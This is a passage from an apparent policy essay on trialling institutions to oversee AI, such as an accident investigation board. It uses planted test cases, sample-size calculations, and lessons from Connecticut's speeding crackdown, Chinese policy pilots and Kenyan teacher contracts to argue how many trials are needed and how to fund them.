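| Cost | What everyone spends, including people outside the institution | Accounts, donated time and computing, and the companies' own expenses |
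| Legitimacy | Whether those affected accept its right to decide | Whether the losers comply; surveys of people who dislike a decision |
| Resistance to capture | Whether it decides the same way when someone gains from bending it | Identical cases under different company names; people hired to influence it |

A good board avoids false alarms as well as misses. A board that blames the AI model for every accident will find every fault the organisers planted in a model, so some of the files should describe accidents with another cause, such as a careless user. Real cases have no known correct answer, but two teams can judge the same case and compare findings. If they agree, they may still share a mistake, but if they often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong.

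The average time to close a case can make a slow institution look fast. If a board closes thirty cases in twenty days each and still has ten open after two hundred days, the average is twenty days, which leaves out the ten hardest cases. The share of all cases closed within thirty days, here 75%, is a more useful measure.

Costs are also easy to miss when somebody else pays them. METR's own accounts, for example, would greatly understate the cost of its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI paid for the computing.

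To judge whether a board is seen as legitimate, the organisers should ask people who disagree with its decisions, because almost anyone will accept a board that agrees with them. Pollsters could describe the same unpopular decision to two thousand people, telling half of them that the board made it and the other half that a minister did. If 55% accept the decision from the board and 40% accept it from the minister, the difference is a rough measure of how much the board adds to acceptance. The organisers should also record whether companies follow findings they dislike, because behaviour is better evidence than poll answers.

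To test for capture, organisers could prepare twenty case files in two versions that differ only in the company's name, and give the versions to different panels. If the panels are more lenient with a company that helped pay for the trial, the design has a serious problem. The organisers could also warn staff that someone may try to get a finding softened, then give a former lobbyist a budget and a month to try. Neither test would detect capture that develops over many years.

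Improving one measure can make another worse. A board can usually decide faster by checking less, and it may win the companies' acceptance by never criticising them. Organisers who combine all five measures into one score can choose the weights afterwards to get the result they want, so setting a minimum for each measure at the start is safer.

Campbell expected people to start treating any published measure as the goal. As a partial remedy, he proposed using several measures with different weaknesses, letting the political opposition add its own, and keeping the basic records open to auditors from both parties. For the accident board, AI companies and their critics could each nominate one measure before the trial begins.

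### The speeding crackdown in Connecticut

A bad comparison can easily make a reform look more effective than it was. In 1955 Connecticut had 324 road deaths, a record. Governor Abraham Ribicoff began an unusually severe crackdown on speeding, and the following year there were 284. He announced that the programme had saved 40 lives.

Campbell and the sociologist Laurence Ross examined nine years of figures. Deaths had risen and fallen sharply before the crackdown, and two of the earlier rises were larger than the fall of 40. Deaths might also have fallen because the weather was drier in 1956 or because more drivers had bought seat belts. The governor had acted after the worst year on record, and a better year usually follows an exceptionally bad one even if nobody does anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

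To deal with these doubts, Campbell and Ross compared Connecticut with four similar states. Deaths fell in those states too in 1956, which suggested that the governor had claimed too much. But over the next three years Connecticut's death rate fell faster than theirs, and Campbell and Ross concluded that the crackdown had some effect. It also had side effects. More people drove with suspended licences, and judges may have become more reluctant to convict.

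Regression to the mean is a particular danger when judging institutions that governments create in a policy window. Suppose a country has 12, 15, 11 and then 27 serious AI incidents in successive years. Alarmed, it sets up a board, and the next year it has 16 incidents. The board will get credit for preventing eleven incidents, although 16 is more than the country had in any year before the bad one. Organisers who run a trial before the shock largely avoid this problem, because they don't choose the date in response to a terrible year.

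Changes in record-keeping can make a good reform look bad. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, reported petty thefts rose sharply, largely because officers began to record complaints they had previously ignored. Reported murders, which are harder to leave unrecorded, hardly changed. An accident board that makes reporting easier will probably also make accidents seem to increase. Its evaluators should look separately at incidents so severe that companies could not have hidden them before.

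### Finding a fair comparison

Campbell preferred to assign places or people to a reform at random, because any other difference between the groups is then due to chance. He suggested that politicians could lobby over which places were eligible for a pilot, and a public lottery could then choose one place from each matched pair. He also suggested that when a government can't introduce a reform everywhere at once, it could draw lots for the order and compare early places with late ones.

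If a lottery is unacceptable, a strict cut-off can provide some of the same evidence. A board with few staff might score every incident from 0 to 100 for severity and investigate only those scoring 70 or more. Incidents that score 69 and 71 are nearly alike, so if companies fix the underlying fault much more often just above the cut-off than just below it, the investigation is probably the reason. The method needs many incidents near the cut-off, and it fails if officials adjust the scores of cases they want to investigate.

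Random assignment can be used to test real government programmes without strong financial incentives, tight control or a small scale, though people once thought it required all three. MDRC's *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments* recounts how support for it grew between 1970 and the early 2000s, helped by studies of American welfare reform.

A trial without random assignment can still be useful. Campbell argued that a critic should have to offer a plausible rival explanation, because one that is merely possible does not invalidate a result. Evaluators can then check that explanation, for example by looking up the rainfall if a critic says that dry weather explains a fall in road deaths.

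### Thirty cases without a mistake

Planted cases are the most direct way to measure the quality of decisions, but they are hard to make well. The people who designed the board shouldn't write them, because designers tend to think of the faults their own procedure will catch. If the board also handles real incidents, the organisers can mix the planted cases in with them so that the staff don't make a special effort. Somebody outside the board must keep a list of the planted cases and withdraw each one before the board publishes a finding on it.

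Suppose a board investigates 30 planted cases and gets every one right. If its true failure rate on such cases is *p*, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)³⁰. At a failure rate of 9.5%, that chance is 5%. The usual way to express this is that the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, so a board with a perfect record may still fail in nearly one case in ten. The general formula for *n* cases without a failure, which Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive for small medical trials, is:

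upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The board would need 59 cases without a failure to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. If doctors in Utah found no errors in the first 250 prescription renewals for a class of drug, the bound would be about 1.2%. One failure in 30 cases would give a bound of about 15%, compared with 9.5% if there were none.

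For more than thirty cases, dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this shortcut but also advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. That advice also applies to real incidents, where "no known mistakes" may mean only that nobody went back to check.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the board will face later. If the thirty files are variations on three stories, the organisers may have learned little more than they would have from three cases, and the upper bound after three successes is 63%. If every file concerns a data leak, a perfect score is almost no evidence of how the board would handle sabotage.

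Planted cases are also good for stress tests, because the organisers can change the conditions and keep the difficulty the same. They might give the board 30 files in an ordinary month and 30 similar ones during a week when it receives five times its usual number of reports, its chair is away and a company's lawyers contest every request. If the board solves 29 cases in the calm month and 19 in the bad week, the organisers learn that its accuracy falls under pressure, which the first score alone would not have shown. By raising the workload in stages, they can also see whether accuracy declines gradually or drops sharply at a certain point.

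### Comparing two designs

It takes many more cases to show that one design is better than another. Suppose that a board reaches the right answer in 60% of cases under its present charter, and its designers hope that a new charter will raise this to 75%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. With those two standards, which are conventional, the number of cases needed under each charter is roughly:

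7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 150

The figure 7.85 comes from the two standards. The part in brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance. The improvement the designers hope to find is 0.15. Because the formula divides by the square of this improvement, finding an improvement half as large would take about four times as many cases.

This works only if the cases are independent, and usually they are not. Cases go to particular offices, and those in the same office share a chair, a set of habits and perhaps a stubborn lawyer. Researchers describe this similarity with a correlation between 0 and 1, and correct for it by multiplying the number of cases by a "design effect". *Variability in the performance of preventive services*, the plan for a study of Spanish health centres, gives the standard formula:

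design effect = 1 + (cases per site − 1) × correlation

If each office handles 20 cases and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The designers then need 150 × 2.9 = 435 cases under each charter. That takes 22 offices using the old charter and 22 using the new one, and no country is likely to have 44 offices investigating AI accidents.

Giving each office more cases doesn't help much, because the twentieth case mostly repeats what the first nineteen showed about the office's chair and habits. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, point out that when the number of sites is fixed, a trial may be unable to detect the target effect however many cases each site handles. In this example, with fewer than fifteen offices under each charter, no number of cases would be enough.

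The next table shows the approximate improvement over 60% that the designers would have a good chance of detecting with different numbers of offices.

| Offices under each charter | With 20 cases each | With unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% correct | 84% correct |
| 10 | 81% correct | 78% correct |
| 22 | 75% correct | 73% correct |

### When there are too few sites

Organisers should do this calculation before they recruit anyone. If they have five offices for each charter and expect an improvement of 15 points, they will probably find no clear difference even if the new charter is better, and opponents will then say the trial showed it didn't work. Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, blame an earlier disillusionment with experiments in education partly on the false hopes raised by advocates' wildly optimistic claims.

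Organisers can use a simulation when they have too few real sites. A country can't set up 44 offices, but it can invite 132 people, divide them at random into 44 panels of three, and give every panel the same twenty files. Simulations work better for comparing rules of evidence than for finding out how people behave under pressure.

Alternatively, the same office could use both charters, drawing lots to decide which one applies to each case. Its chair and habits would then affect both sets of results about equally, and the designers would need far fewer offices. But investigators can't forget what they learned under the new charter when they go back to the old one, which would make the two charters look more alike than they are.

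When only one site tries a reform, the best available comparison is often a long series of its results from before and after the change, alongside those of a similar institution that did not change. Campbell warned that this method can detect only abrupt and decisive reforms, because a gradual one can't be distinguished from other changes happening at the same time. A board that wants to learn from its own records should therefore switch to a new procedure in a single day rather than phase it in over a year.

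Organisers could also accept weaker evidence. Carter and Woolson argue that the usual standards can be too strict for a pilot study, because a promising result leads only to another trial. If organisers accepted a 10% chance of wrongly reporting an improvement, and didn't try to detect whether the new charter was worse, they would need about 86 independent cases under each charter, or 13 offices. Weaker evidence is reasonable if a larger trial will follow, but not if a legislature plans to adopt the better charter straight away.

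Organisers can often find faults in a design without comparing it to another. Showing that one charter is somewhat better than another takes hundreds of cases, but a single case can reveal that nobody has the power to rule on a company's objection. The seismologists could see that their four data centres often disagreed without a second group to compare them with. When sites are scarce, a trial should aim mainly to find faults, and its organisers should not claim to have measured how much better the new design is.

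Researchers can eventually learn more from several small trials than from one, as long as the trials use the same measures. Campbell thought social scientists expected too much of single experiments, and he wanted governments to keep testing a reform in each place that adopted it.

### China's experiments in richer places

Even a well-measured trial can mislead if it takes place under unusual conditions. External validity is the degree to which a trial's result holds in other places, at larger scale or under greater stress. The largest body of evidence about it comes from China, where since the 1980s the central government has tried policies in selected places before deciding whether to extend them nationwide.

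*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to identify 633 policy experiments between 1980 and 2020. The government says the places it chooses for experiments should be representative, but in 80.7% of the experiments the chosen places were richer on average than those left out.

The economists trace nearly half of this bias to politics. Leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22% more likely to be promoted, and cities whose leaders had more to gain from promotion joined more experiments. Ministers also favoured places they knew. When a new minister had worked in a province, the ministry assigned it about 29% more experiments.

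Local officials then worked unusually hard to make the experiments succeed, spending about 5% more on the policy area concerned during a trial. When a policy became national, the places that joined later did not increase their spending similarly. Wang and Yang estimate that, after national adoption, a policy's effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller outside the trial sites than it had been during the trials.

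The central government did not fully allow for any of this, and it sometimes mistook luck for success. When a county's land-sale income doubled for reasons unrelated to the policy on trial, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. Wang and Yang describe this as a form of capture because the information that reaches decision-makers is biased, even if nobody bribes them.

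Testing a reform at unrepresentative sites can hide its harms. In one experiment, starting in 2003, provinces dealt directly with selected counties, bypassing the cities in between. Richer counties benefited, but poorer ones did worse than before. Wang and Yang calculate that extending the reform to every county would have produced no net gain. Most of the first sites were rich, so the early results made the reform look much better than it was. Later rounds included poorer counties, and the government ended the experiment in 2015 without extending it nationwide.

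Wang and Yang did not study whether China would have done better without experiments. The government dropped about 46% of the policies it tried, and some of those might otherwise have become national mistakes. The 74% figure also doesn't apply to trials in general. It concerns economic growth, which many of the policies were not mainly meant to increase, and it comes from a system where successful trials help officials win promotion. Wang and Yang note that research on American states found much less bias towards richer places.

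But an AI trial could easily have the same faults. The organisers of the accident board might recruit the three companies with the best safety teams, borrow the country's finest investigators for a year and give them a budget that no permanent board would get. As with the firms in Britain's financial sandbox, it would be hard to separate the programme's effect from the quality of its participants. The organisers could reduce the problem by choosing companies by lot from all the large developers, hiring staff at the salaries a permanent board would pay, and recording every extra hour and dollar contributed.

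Wang and Yang found that sites were closer to representative when Beijing assigned them than when local governments volunteered. But Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) report in *Laboratories of Autocracy* that tighter central control since 2013 has reduced local adaptation, often at a real economic cost. A government can choose the participants without controlling the whole process, and leave them free to work out the details.

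China's government usually ended failed experiments by no longer extending them and seldom announced a cancellation, which makes it harder for others to learn what went wrong. An organiser who promises at the start to publish a final report by a certain date will find it harder to let a bad result go unreported.

### The same contract under two employers

An institution may also stop working when somebody else runs it. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues tested this directly in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018). In earlier trials in several developing countries, schools had improved pupils' results by hiring extra teachers on short contracts, at lower pay than permanent staff. Kenya's government planned to do the same nationwide.

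The researchers chose 192 state primary schools across the country and divided them at random into three equal groups. The first group got no extra teachers. The charity World Vision managed the new teachers in the second group, and the Ministry of Education managed those in the third. Both employers offered the same contracts.

Under the charity, pupils' test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Under the government, the estimated effect was close to zero. That estimate depends partly on how the researchers adjusted for the somewhat higher starting scores in the government's group of schools. They judged the imbalance to be due to chance and found no sign that anyone had tampered with the draw.

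The teachers' characteristics explained little of the gap. The government's teachers waited longer for their pay, and their schools received fewer monitoring visits. The national teachers' union also fought the plan and demanded permanent jobs and union wages for everyone the government hired. Bold and colleagues tentatively suggest that this made the government's teachers doubt that their jobs depended on performance. The charity's small programme didn't provoke the same resistance.

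Timing made things worse because the ministry did not wait for the trial's results. The trial began in June 2010, and that October, under political pressure, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. It did not use the version of the contract that later proved most effective, in which schools paid higher salaries and trained parents' committees to oversee the teachers. Scores rose by about 0.4 standard deviations under that version, although few schools tried it.

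Campbell warned that people who copy a successful reform may leave out the part that made it work. The Kenyan government copied the contract exactly, but teachers may not have believed that the government would enforce it. An accident board could similarly succeed partly because a non-profit ran it. Engineers who spoke freely to its investigators might become much more careful if the same investigators worked for a government that could prosecute their employer. Industry groups that ignored a board covering three companies might fight one that covered every company.

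If a government intends to run the permanent institution, it should therefore run at least part of the trial. The Kenyan researchers could see the problem because they tested two employers side by side. For the accident board, a non-profit and a public agency could each investigate a randomly chosen half of the incidents under the same charter. The results would still not reflect the opposition a larger board might provoke, so the organisers should ask likely opponents early what they would do if the board became permanent.

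### What only a crisis can test

A trial in calm conditions can show whether a procedure makes sense, how often it gives the right answer in familiar cases and what it costs in an ordinary month. Stress tests can go further by adding work, removing key people and supplying false information. Neither will show whether a president would wait for the board's finding while voters demanded action, or whether a company would obey an order that might bankrupt it.

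The organisers can get some indirect evidence about such choices. They can check which procedures officials followed and which they ignored in smaller emergencies, such as the two-week ban on Anthropic's models. They can also ask for commitments that would be awkward to break, such as a company's signed agreement to hand over its logs within a day or pay a large penalty. A company that refuses to sign in a quiet year is unlikely to be more helpful in a crisis.

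A crisis may also differ in kind from anything the organisers planted, as Covid-19 did from the influenza in Exercise Cygnus. To test how a board copes with surprise, the organisers can ask outsiders to write a few cases that fit none of the charter's categories. Since these cases may have no correct answer, the organisers would score the board on whether it noticed that its usual method didn't apply and called for help.

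The final report should state the conditions behind each result. For example, it should say "The board found the cause in 57 of 60 planted cases, with its normal workload and companies that had agreed to cooperate" rather than "The board finds the cause in 95% of cases." A minister can then see how far a real emergency would be from anything the board has faced. Officials who see only the percentage may rely on it in an emergency.

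### Accuracy and the right to decide

A board can be very good at finding the causes of accidents and still have no right to shut a model down. Planted cases can measure how accurately a testing body answers questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a model would help someone make a weapon. But there is no answer key for whether a one in 10,000 chance of such help is acceptable in return for a model that speeds up medical research.

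Surveys don't settle this either, because they measure whether people accept an institution, and people may accept one because they know little about it. Suppose 80% of the public trust the accident board, but most of them don't know that the companies nominated half its members. If trust falls to 45% when pollsters mention this, the first figure was a poor reason to give the board more power. An unpopular court, on the other hand, may still have the right to rule against a majority.

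A country might therefore reasonably choose the less accurate of two institutions. If a panel of company engineers got 90% of planted cases right and a public board got 85%, lawmakers could still prefer the public board because they could question its members, overrule it and replace them. They would know from the trial to expect about five fewer correct decisions in every hundred. The legislature, or perhaps a citizens' assembly, should decide whether to accept that loss of accuracy, since the people who ran the trial have no special authority to do so.

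## How many trials are needed and how many exist

Researchers have designed far more institutions for AI than anyone has tried out. There seems to be no public register of designs or trials, so any count is a minimum, but published work shows roughly how many reach each stage.

Most proposed institutions are never tried. In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024) announced grants of $15,000 each for six designs of global institutions, including an organisation that would enforce a moratorium on AGI and a certification scheme modelled on the Fair Trade label. Under the institute's *Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI*, the winners were to write research papers, not run trials. Each grant would not have paid for much else, and five of the six designs need several governments to agree before anything can start. Two or three companies could try the sixth, the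 certification scheme, without a treaty.

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) cites a list of fourteen proposals for a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory named after the European centre for particle physics. One would have a budget of €35 billion and 3,000 staff. *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (Millennium Project, 2026) outlines five models of global governance, and *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) describes another. With the nine entries from the 2024 hackathon in San Francisco, that makes 35 designs, though some overlap.

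| Stage | Approximate number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Written proposal | 35 | The designs above |
| Exercise or simulation | 6 | CISA's two exercises, Intelligence Rising, MoltJournal, Rehm's fishery, the Delegation Dilemma experiment |
| Advisory trial | 14 | Anthropic's public constitution, OpenAI's ten grants and its 2025 survey, vTaiwan on AI, Engaged California |
| Legal force, testing AI products | At least 3 | Sandboxes in Spain, Utah and Texas |
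| Legal force, testing the overseers | 1, not yet begun | Connecticut's verifier pilot |

Nearly all of the fourteen advisory trials are about finding out what the public wants from AI. None includes a board that investigates accidents or a verifier that examines models. Meanwhile, California, Illinois and New York have passed laws for permanent systems of verifiers, audits and registration without testing them first.

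### What the money is for

| Budget | Amount | Main purpose | Set aside for trials of AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's design grants, 2024 | $90,000 in total | Six research papers | None |
| Wallsten's proposed institute | $12 million a year | Analysis of AI governance | None |
| CAISI at present | $15 million a year | Testing models and setting standards | None announced |
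| CAISI, estimated need | $84 million a year | The same, on a larger scale | None announced |
| Anthropic's research fund, 2026 | $200 million in total | Trials and evaluations of economic policy | None announced |

Wallsten's institute does not exist yet. It would have fourteen resident scholars studying questions such as whether companies' safety policies restrain them and what went wrong when governance failed. Their findings could help a government decide what to try. Wallsten also proposes a test that many trials lack: if the institute has not informed any decision after five years, its founders should redesign or close it.

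Watney's figure of $84 million a year for CAISI matches an estimate by IFP, a think tank he co-founded. IFP puts the office's current operating budget at $15 million. Jay Obernolte, a congressman sponsoring a bill to establish the office in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop. These figures are for running a permanent office. A larger CAISI could host trials, but somebody would have to add them to its duties.

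The largest sum comes from an AI company, Anthropic, which has pledged $200 million for research (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI*). *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (Anthropic, 2026) lists five priorities, including retraining, income support and giving workers a stake in AI's profits, but none of them is AI oversight. Anthropic has not said how much will go to trials and how much to evaluating existing programmes. Most projects will receive between $5 million and $30 million, so the money would pay for roughly seven to forty.

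Some of those projects could still test an institution. Anthropic suggests pilots of regional development authorities, which would coordinate investment in places that AI disrupts. It also suggests a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands its programmes for job seekers to see how well the programmes work under strain.

All these budgets are tiny beside spending on AI itself. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in total in 2026, much of it on data centres. That is about $84 million an hour, so the larger CAISI would cost as much in a year as these companies spend in an hour. The comparison makes it hard to argue that the world can't afford trials, but it doesn't show how much funding they should get, because a trial needs a few skilled people and a data centre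 needs many chips.

Several writers say society does too little of this work. Weyl and colleagues say that for every dollar spent on making AI more capable, only "a tiny fraction" goes to the institutions, education and civic life that must absorb it. In Philea's *The trouble with our institutions* (2026), Mulgan and Juha Leppanen complain of "very little work" on designing institutions for AI. They run an organisation that designs institutions, so they would benefit if funders agreed. *Experimenting with Science and Structure in Government* (Correa, 2026) is an interview with Seemay Chou, who funds new kinds of research organisation. She thinks much remains unknown because people have tried so few things, though she is talking about science, not AI oversight. None of them estimates how large the shortfall is or how many trials would be enough.

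### From 22 trials to 440

A rough estimate can start from the share of designs that work. Suppose it is one in ten, and that every trial tests a different design and correctly shows whether it works. The chance that *n* independent trials all fail is 0.9ⁿ. After 22 trials this has fallen just below 10%, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

That is enough for one function, such as investigating accidents. If a country needs working designs for ten functions and runs 22 trials for each, its chance of success in all ten is only 0.90¹⁰, or about 35%. To have a 90% chance of covering all ten, it needs about a 99% chance for each, which takes 44 trials per function and 440 altogether:

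(1 − 0.9⁴⁴)¹⁰ ≈ 0.91

The answer depends heavily on the first assumption.

| Share of designs that work | Trials for one function | Trials for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 45 | 890 |
| 1 in 10 | 22 | 440 |
| 1 in 5 | 11 | 210 |
| 1 in 2 | 4 | 70 |

Nobody has measured what share of prototype AI institutions work. China's government kept a little over half of the policies it tried, but the share that worked was probably lower, since it sometimes mistook luck for success.

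Covering all ten functions is also a demanding target. A hundred trials, ten for each function, would have only about a 1% chance of meeting it, but would on average produce working designs for six or seven functions. A government that started with the most dangerous gaps might reasonably be satisfied with that.

Cheap tests, such as careful reading and simulations, can reduce the number of expensive full trials. Suppose ten of a country's 100 designs work, and the cheap tests eliminate half of the 90 that don't. Ten of the remaining 55 designs work, or nearly one in five, so the country needs 12 full trials per function instead of 22.

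Mistakes in judging the trials push the number needed back up. If organisers recognise a working design only 80% of the time, they need 28 trials for one function. If they also pass 5% of bad designs, they will on average approve one bad design and fewer than two good ones in 22 trials. Any design that passes should therefore go through a second trial before a government relies on it.

Shared flaws are a more serious problem. For example, all the designs for an accident board might depend on companies keeping honest logs, and could all fail if companies don't. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a flaw that ruins every design for a function, while the average share of working designs stays at one in ten. The country then needs 27 trials for a 90% chance of success. If the chance of a shared flaw is 10%, no number of trials is enough to exceed 90%. And if each of the ten functions has its own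 5% chance of a shared flaw, the chance of covering all ten cannot exceed 60%.

The simple formula gives the fourteen advisory trials of public input a 77% chance of including a design that works. The true chance is probably lower, because many of the trials relied on similar online methods. Accident investigation has had no trials, so the chance there is zero.

### Why states wait for one another

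The fifty American states could run many trials, but each has a reason to let another go first. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models two neighbouring districts, which might be states or countries. Each picks a policy and decides whether to pay for an experiment that could improve it. After seeing both results, each adopts either its own policy or its neighbour's.

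Suppose a trial of an accident board costs $3 million, has a 40% chance of success and, if it succeeds, is worth $10 million to each of two identical states. A state on its own would run the trial, because the expected gain is $4 million. But if its neighbour is already running one, the state can wait and copy the result. Its own trial would then help only if it succeeded and the neighbour's failed, which has a 24% chance (0.4 × 0.6). The expected gain is $2.4 million, less than the cost, so the state waits. Yet for the two states together, the expected gain from a second trial is $4.8 million, more than the cost, since both could use the design.

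The waste grows with the number of states. If fifty identical states faced the same costs and benefits, they would do best to run nine trials between them, but once one state had started, the others would still prefer to wait.

States may also choose the wrong policies to test. A state that wants its neighbour to share the work of experimenting can pick a design that the neighbour would find awkward to copy. Callander and Harstad show that a state may even move away from the policy it likes best to do this. Other states then learn less from the trials than they could. The temptation is strongest among similar states, which could otherwise copy one another easily. Callander and Harstad also point out that Brandeis's state laboratories may not benefit the rest of the country, even if they pose no risk to it.

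Their main remedy is a kind of tournament in which states experiment first and a central government later imposes one of their policies on everyone. This gives each state a reason to take part, because it may otherwise have to live with a neighbour's policy, and a reason to choose something with wide appeal. Andrews (2015) gives the example of the Affordable Care Act, the federal health insurance law, which drew on an earlier Massachusetts law. No state had promised in advance to accept the winning policy.

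The tournament helps in fewer situations than this example suggests. In the model with *n* districts, each with a chance *p* of success, leaving the districts alone is always better if *n* is at least 1/*p*. So if one design in ten works, a tournament can help only when fewer than ten states take part. The two-district version has an exception when a uniform policy is valuable enough in itself. That may apply to AI, because the same models are sold in every state.

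A fee can work better than a tournament. In the example above, suppose a state that copies its neighbour's design must pay the neighbour $1.5 million. A state whose trial succeeds will then either collect the fee or avoid paying it, which adds 0.4 × $1.5 million, or $600,000, to the expected gain from its own trial. This brings the expected gain to $3 million, just enough to cover the cost. Callander and Harstad find that the right fee can lead to the best possible outcome without a central government imposing a policy. But rewards can also distort trials, as promotions for successful local leaders did in China.

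Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, use a model of voting and also conclude that decentralised democracies experiment too little, but they find that centralised ones usually experiment too much. Giving the whole job to the federal government might therefore lead to too many trials instead of too few. Both models leave out a lot, such as governors who enjoy being first. Several states have passed laws on independent verification without anyone offering them a fee.

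### Rival bodies with one mission

A single government can avoid free-riding by paying for all the trials itself, because it also gets all the results. Watney's idea of chartering two or three organisations with the same mission would work this way. He raises it only as a question and doesn't explain how to do it, but the accident board shows what it might involve.

One organisation could station investigators inside AI companies. Another could work like a court, demanding records and hearing arguments from both sides. A third could pay engineers for evidence of accidents their employers had hidden. All three would get the same thirty planted cases, and the government would compare how many causes each found, how long each took and how much each spent.

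If only one design in ten works, three rivals have a 27% chance of including one that works. If half of all designs work, the chance is 88%, so it makes sense to charter rivals after cheaper tests have removed the weakest designs. The rivals also need to fail for different reasons. Three boards that all depended on companies' goodwill would cost three times as much as one and provide little more evidence.

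As with verifiers, the government should assign real accidents at random, so that companies can't pick the gentlest investigator.

The hardest part may be closing the unsuccessful trials, because their staff and supporters will find reasons to keep them open. In Correa's interview, Loren DeJonge Schulman, who works on government capacity at the Federation of American Scientists, says that a new government team may last only about three years, and that its ending doesn't necessarily mean it was a bad idea. She wants government to get better at starting such teams and to accept that some will be temporary. Staff would find this easier to accept if they had jobs to go back to, so each charter should set a closing date and arrange for their return.

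### People or patient money

Watney thinks a new wave of American philanthropy could pay for thousands of projects and organisations, but that there won't be enough people with the judgement to choose and build them. DeJonge Schulman likewise calls talent the final constraint on innovation in government.

Weyl and colleagues disagree with Watney about what is scarce. They argue that societies seldom lack good ideas, but often lack arrangements that let companies, governments and civic groups each contribute what only they can. They also see a shortage of "patient capital", money from people willing to wait years for results. Each side has an interest in its answer. Watney's essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs, and Weyl helps to run several organisations that patient donors might support.

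Small projects attract plenty of applicants. Nearly 1,000 competed for OpenAI's ten grants, and 130 entered for the Future of Life Institute's sixteen, ten of which were on subjects other than institutions. But someone who can write a good proposal can't necessarily run an accident board. If each of 440 trials needed five experienced people, they would need 2,200 in all, or fewer if people moved from one trial to the next. At $5 million each, the trials would cost $2.2 billion, which the four technology companies spend in about 26 hours. At that scale, people would probably be harder to find than money, as Watney says.

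Inside government, though, money is still short. CAISI has less than a fifth of the funding IFP thinks it needs. There is also good evidence that skilled people are not enough without lasting arrangements. Wallsten recounts that the US government repurposed CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, within eighteen months of creating it. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 even though donors were still willing to support its work. After Exercise Cygnus, the British government had officials who knew what to fix, but it moved them to other jobs.

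The two shortages are connected, because few experienced people will leave a secure job for a pilot that may lose its funding in a year. Weyl and colleagues suggest secondments, in which an employer lends someone to another organisation for a fixed period. They also suggest advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy something that doesn't exist yet. A government might promise five years of inspection work to any verifier that finds at least 90% of the faults planted in a trial. Verifiers could then offer their staff longer contracts, and the government would pay only the verifiers that met the standard.

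### A few large trials or many small ones

If good people are scarce, many small pilots could spread them too thinly. Wallsten accepts that several research institutes with different approaches might produce more robust ideas than one. But he thinks the field has too few people to divide, and that it should build one strong centre before it spreads out. He cites nuclear strategy as a precedent, which he says came mainly from one organisation, the RAND Corporation.

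Anthropic has moved in the same direction because it found many small grants hard to manage at once. Its earlier programme offered research grants of $10,000 to $50,000, but its new fund won't directly support anything below $1 million. That minimum rules out the cheap exercises and simulations that would normally come first.

RAND's history also shows the danger of relying on one centre. Wallsten acknowledges that RAND's researchers assumed people would behave predictably and rationally, which contributed to disastrous mistakes in Vietnam. If one institute designs every trial, all the trials will share its blind spots, and running more of them won't help.

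Suppose a country has sixty suitable people. It could run twelve trials with five people each, and if each trial has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 72%. Or it could run four trials with fifteen people each. To match that 72%, each large trial would need a 27% chance of success, so tripling the team would have to nearly triple its chances. If each large trial had only a 20% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 59%.

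Tripling a five-person team probably adds little to written designs and exercises, because five careful people can find most of the contradictions in a charter. An advisory trial at three AI companies needs a larger team, because five people could hardly investigate incidents at all three, keep the companies cooperating and prepare the planted cases. A country with sixty people available for this work should therefore run many small tests first, then put large teams on the few designs that pass.

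## Keeping a tested design ready for a crisis

A design can pass its tests and then wait years before a government wants it. During that time its staff find other jobs, its legal references go out of date, and the official who understood the charter retires. Keeping the design usable costs far less than testing it did, but somebody has to maintain it every year without knowing whether anyone will ever need it.

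The United States has already discarded one working investigation board. The Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022 to investigate the causes of major cybersecurity failures. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that President Trump dismissed all 15 members on his first full day back in office. They had just begun to investigate Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies. In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), one dismissed member says the board had needed a few years to settle how to run an investigation, and a former member expects any successors to start more or less from scratch. The board was based on an executive order, so the president could dismiss its members without asking Congress.

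### Agreements that wait in a drawer

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), recommends that negotiators draft "off-the-shelf" agreements in quiet years so that nobody has to start from nothing in an emergency. Its example is hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that warm the climate. The United States, Canada and Mexico proposed an amendment to phase them down in 2009, and countries adopted one in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016.

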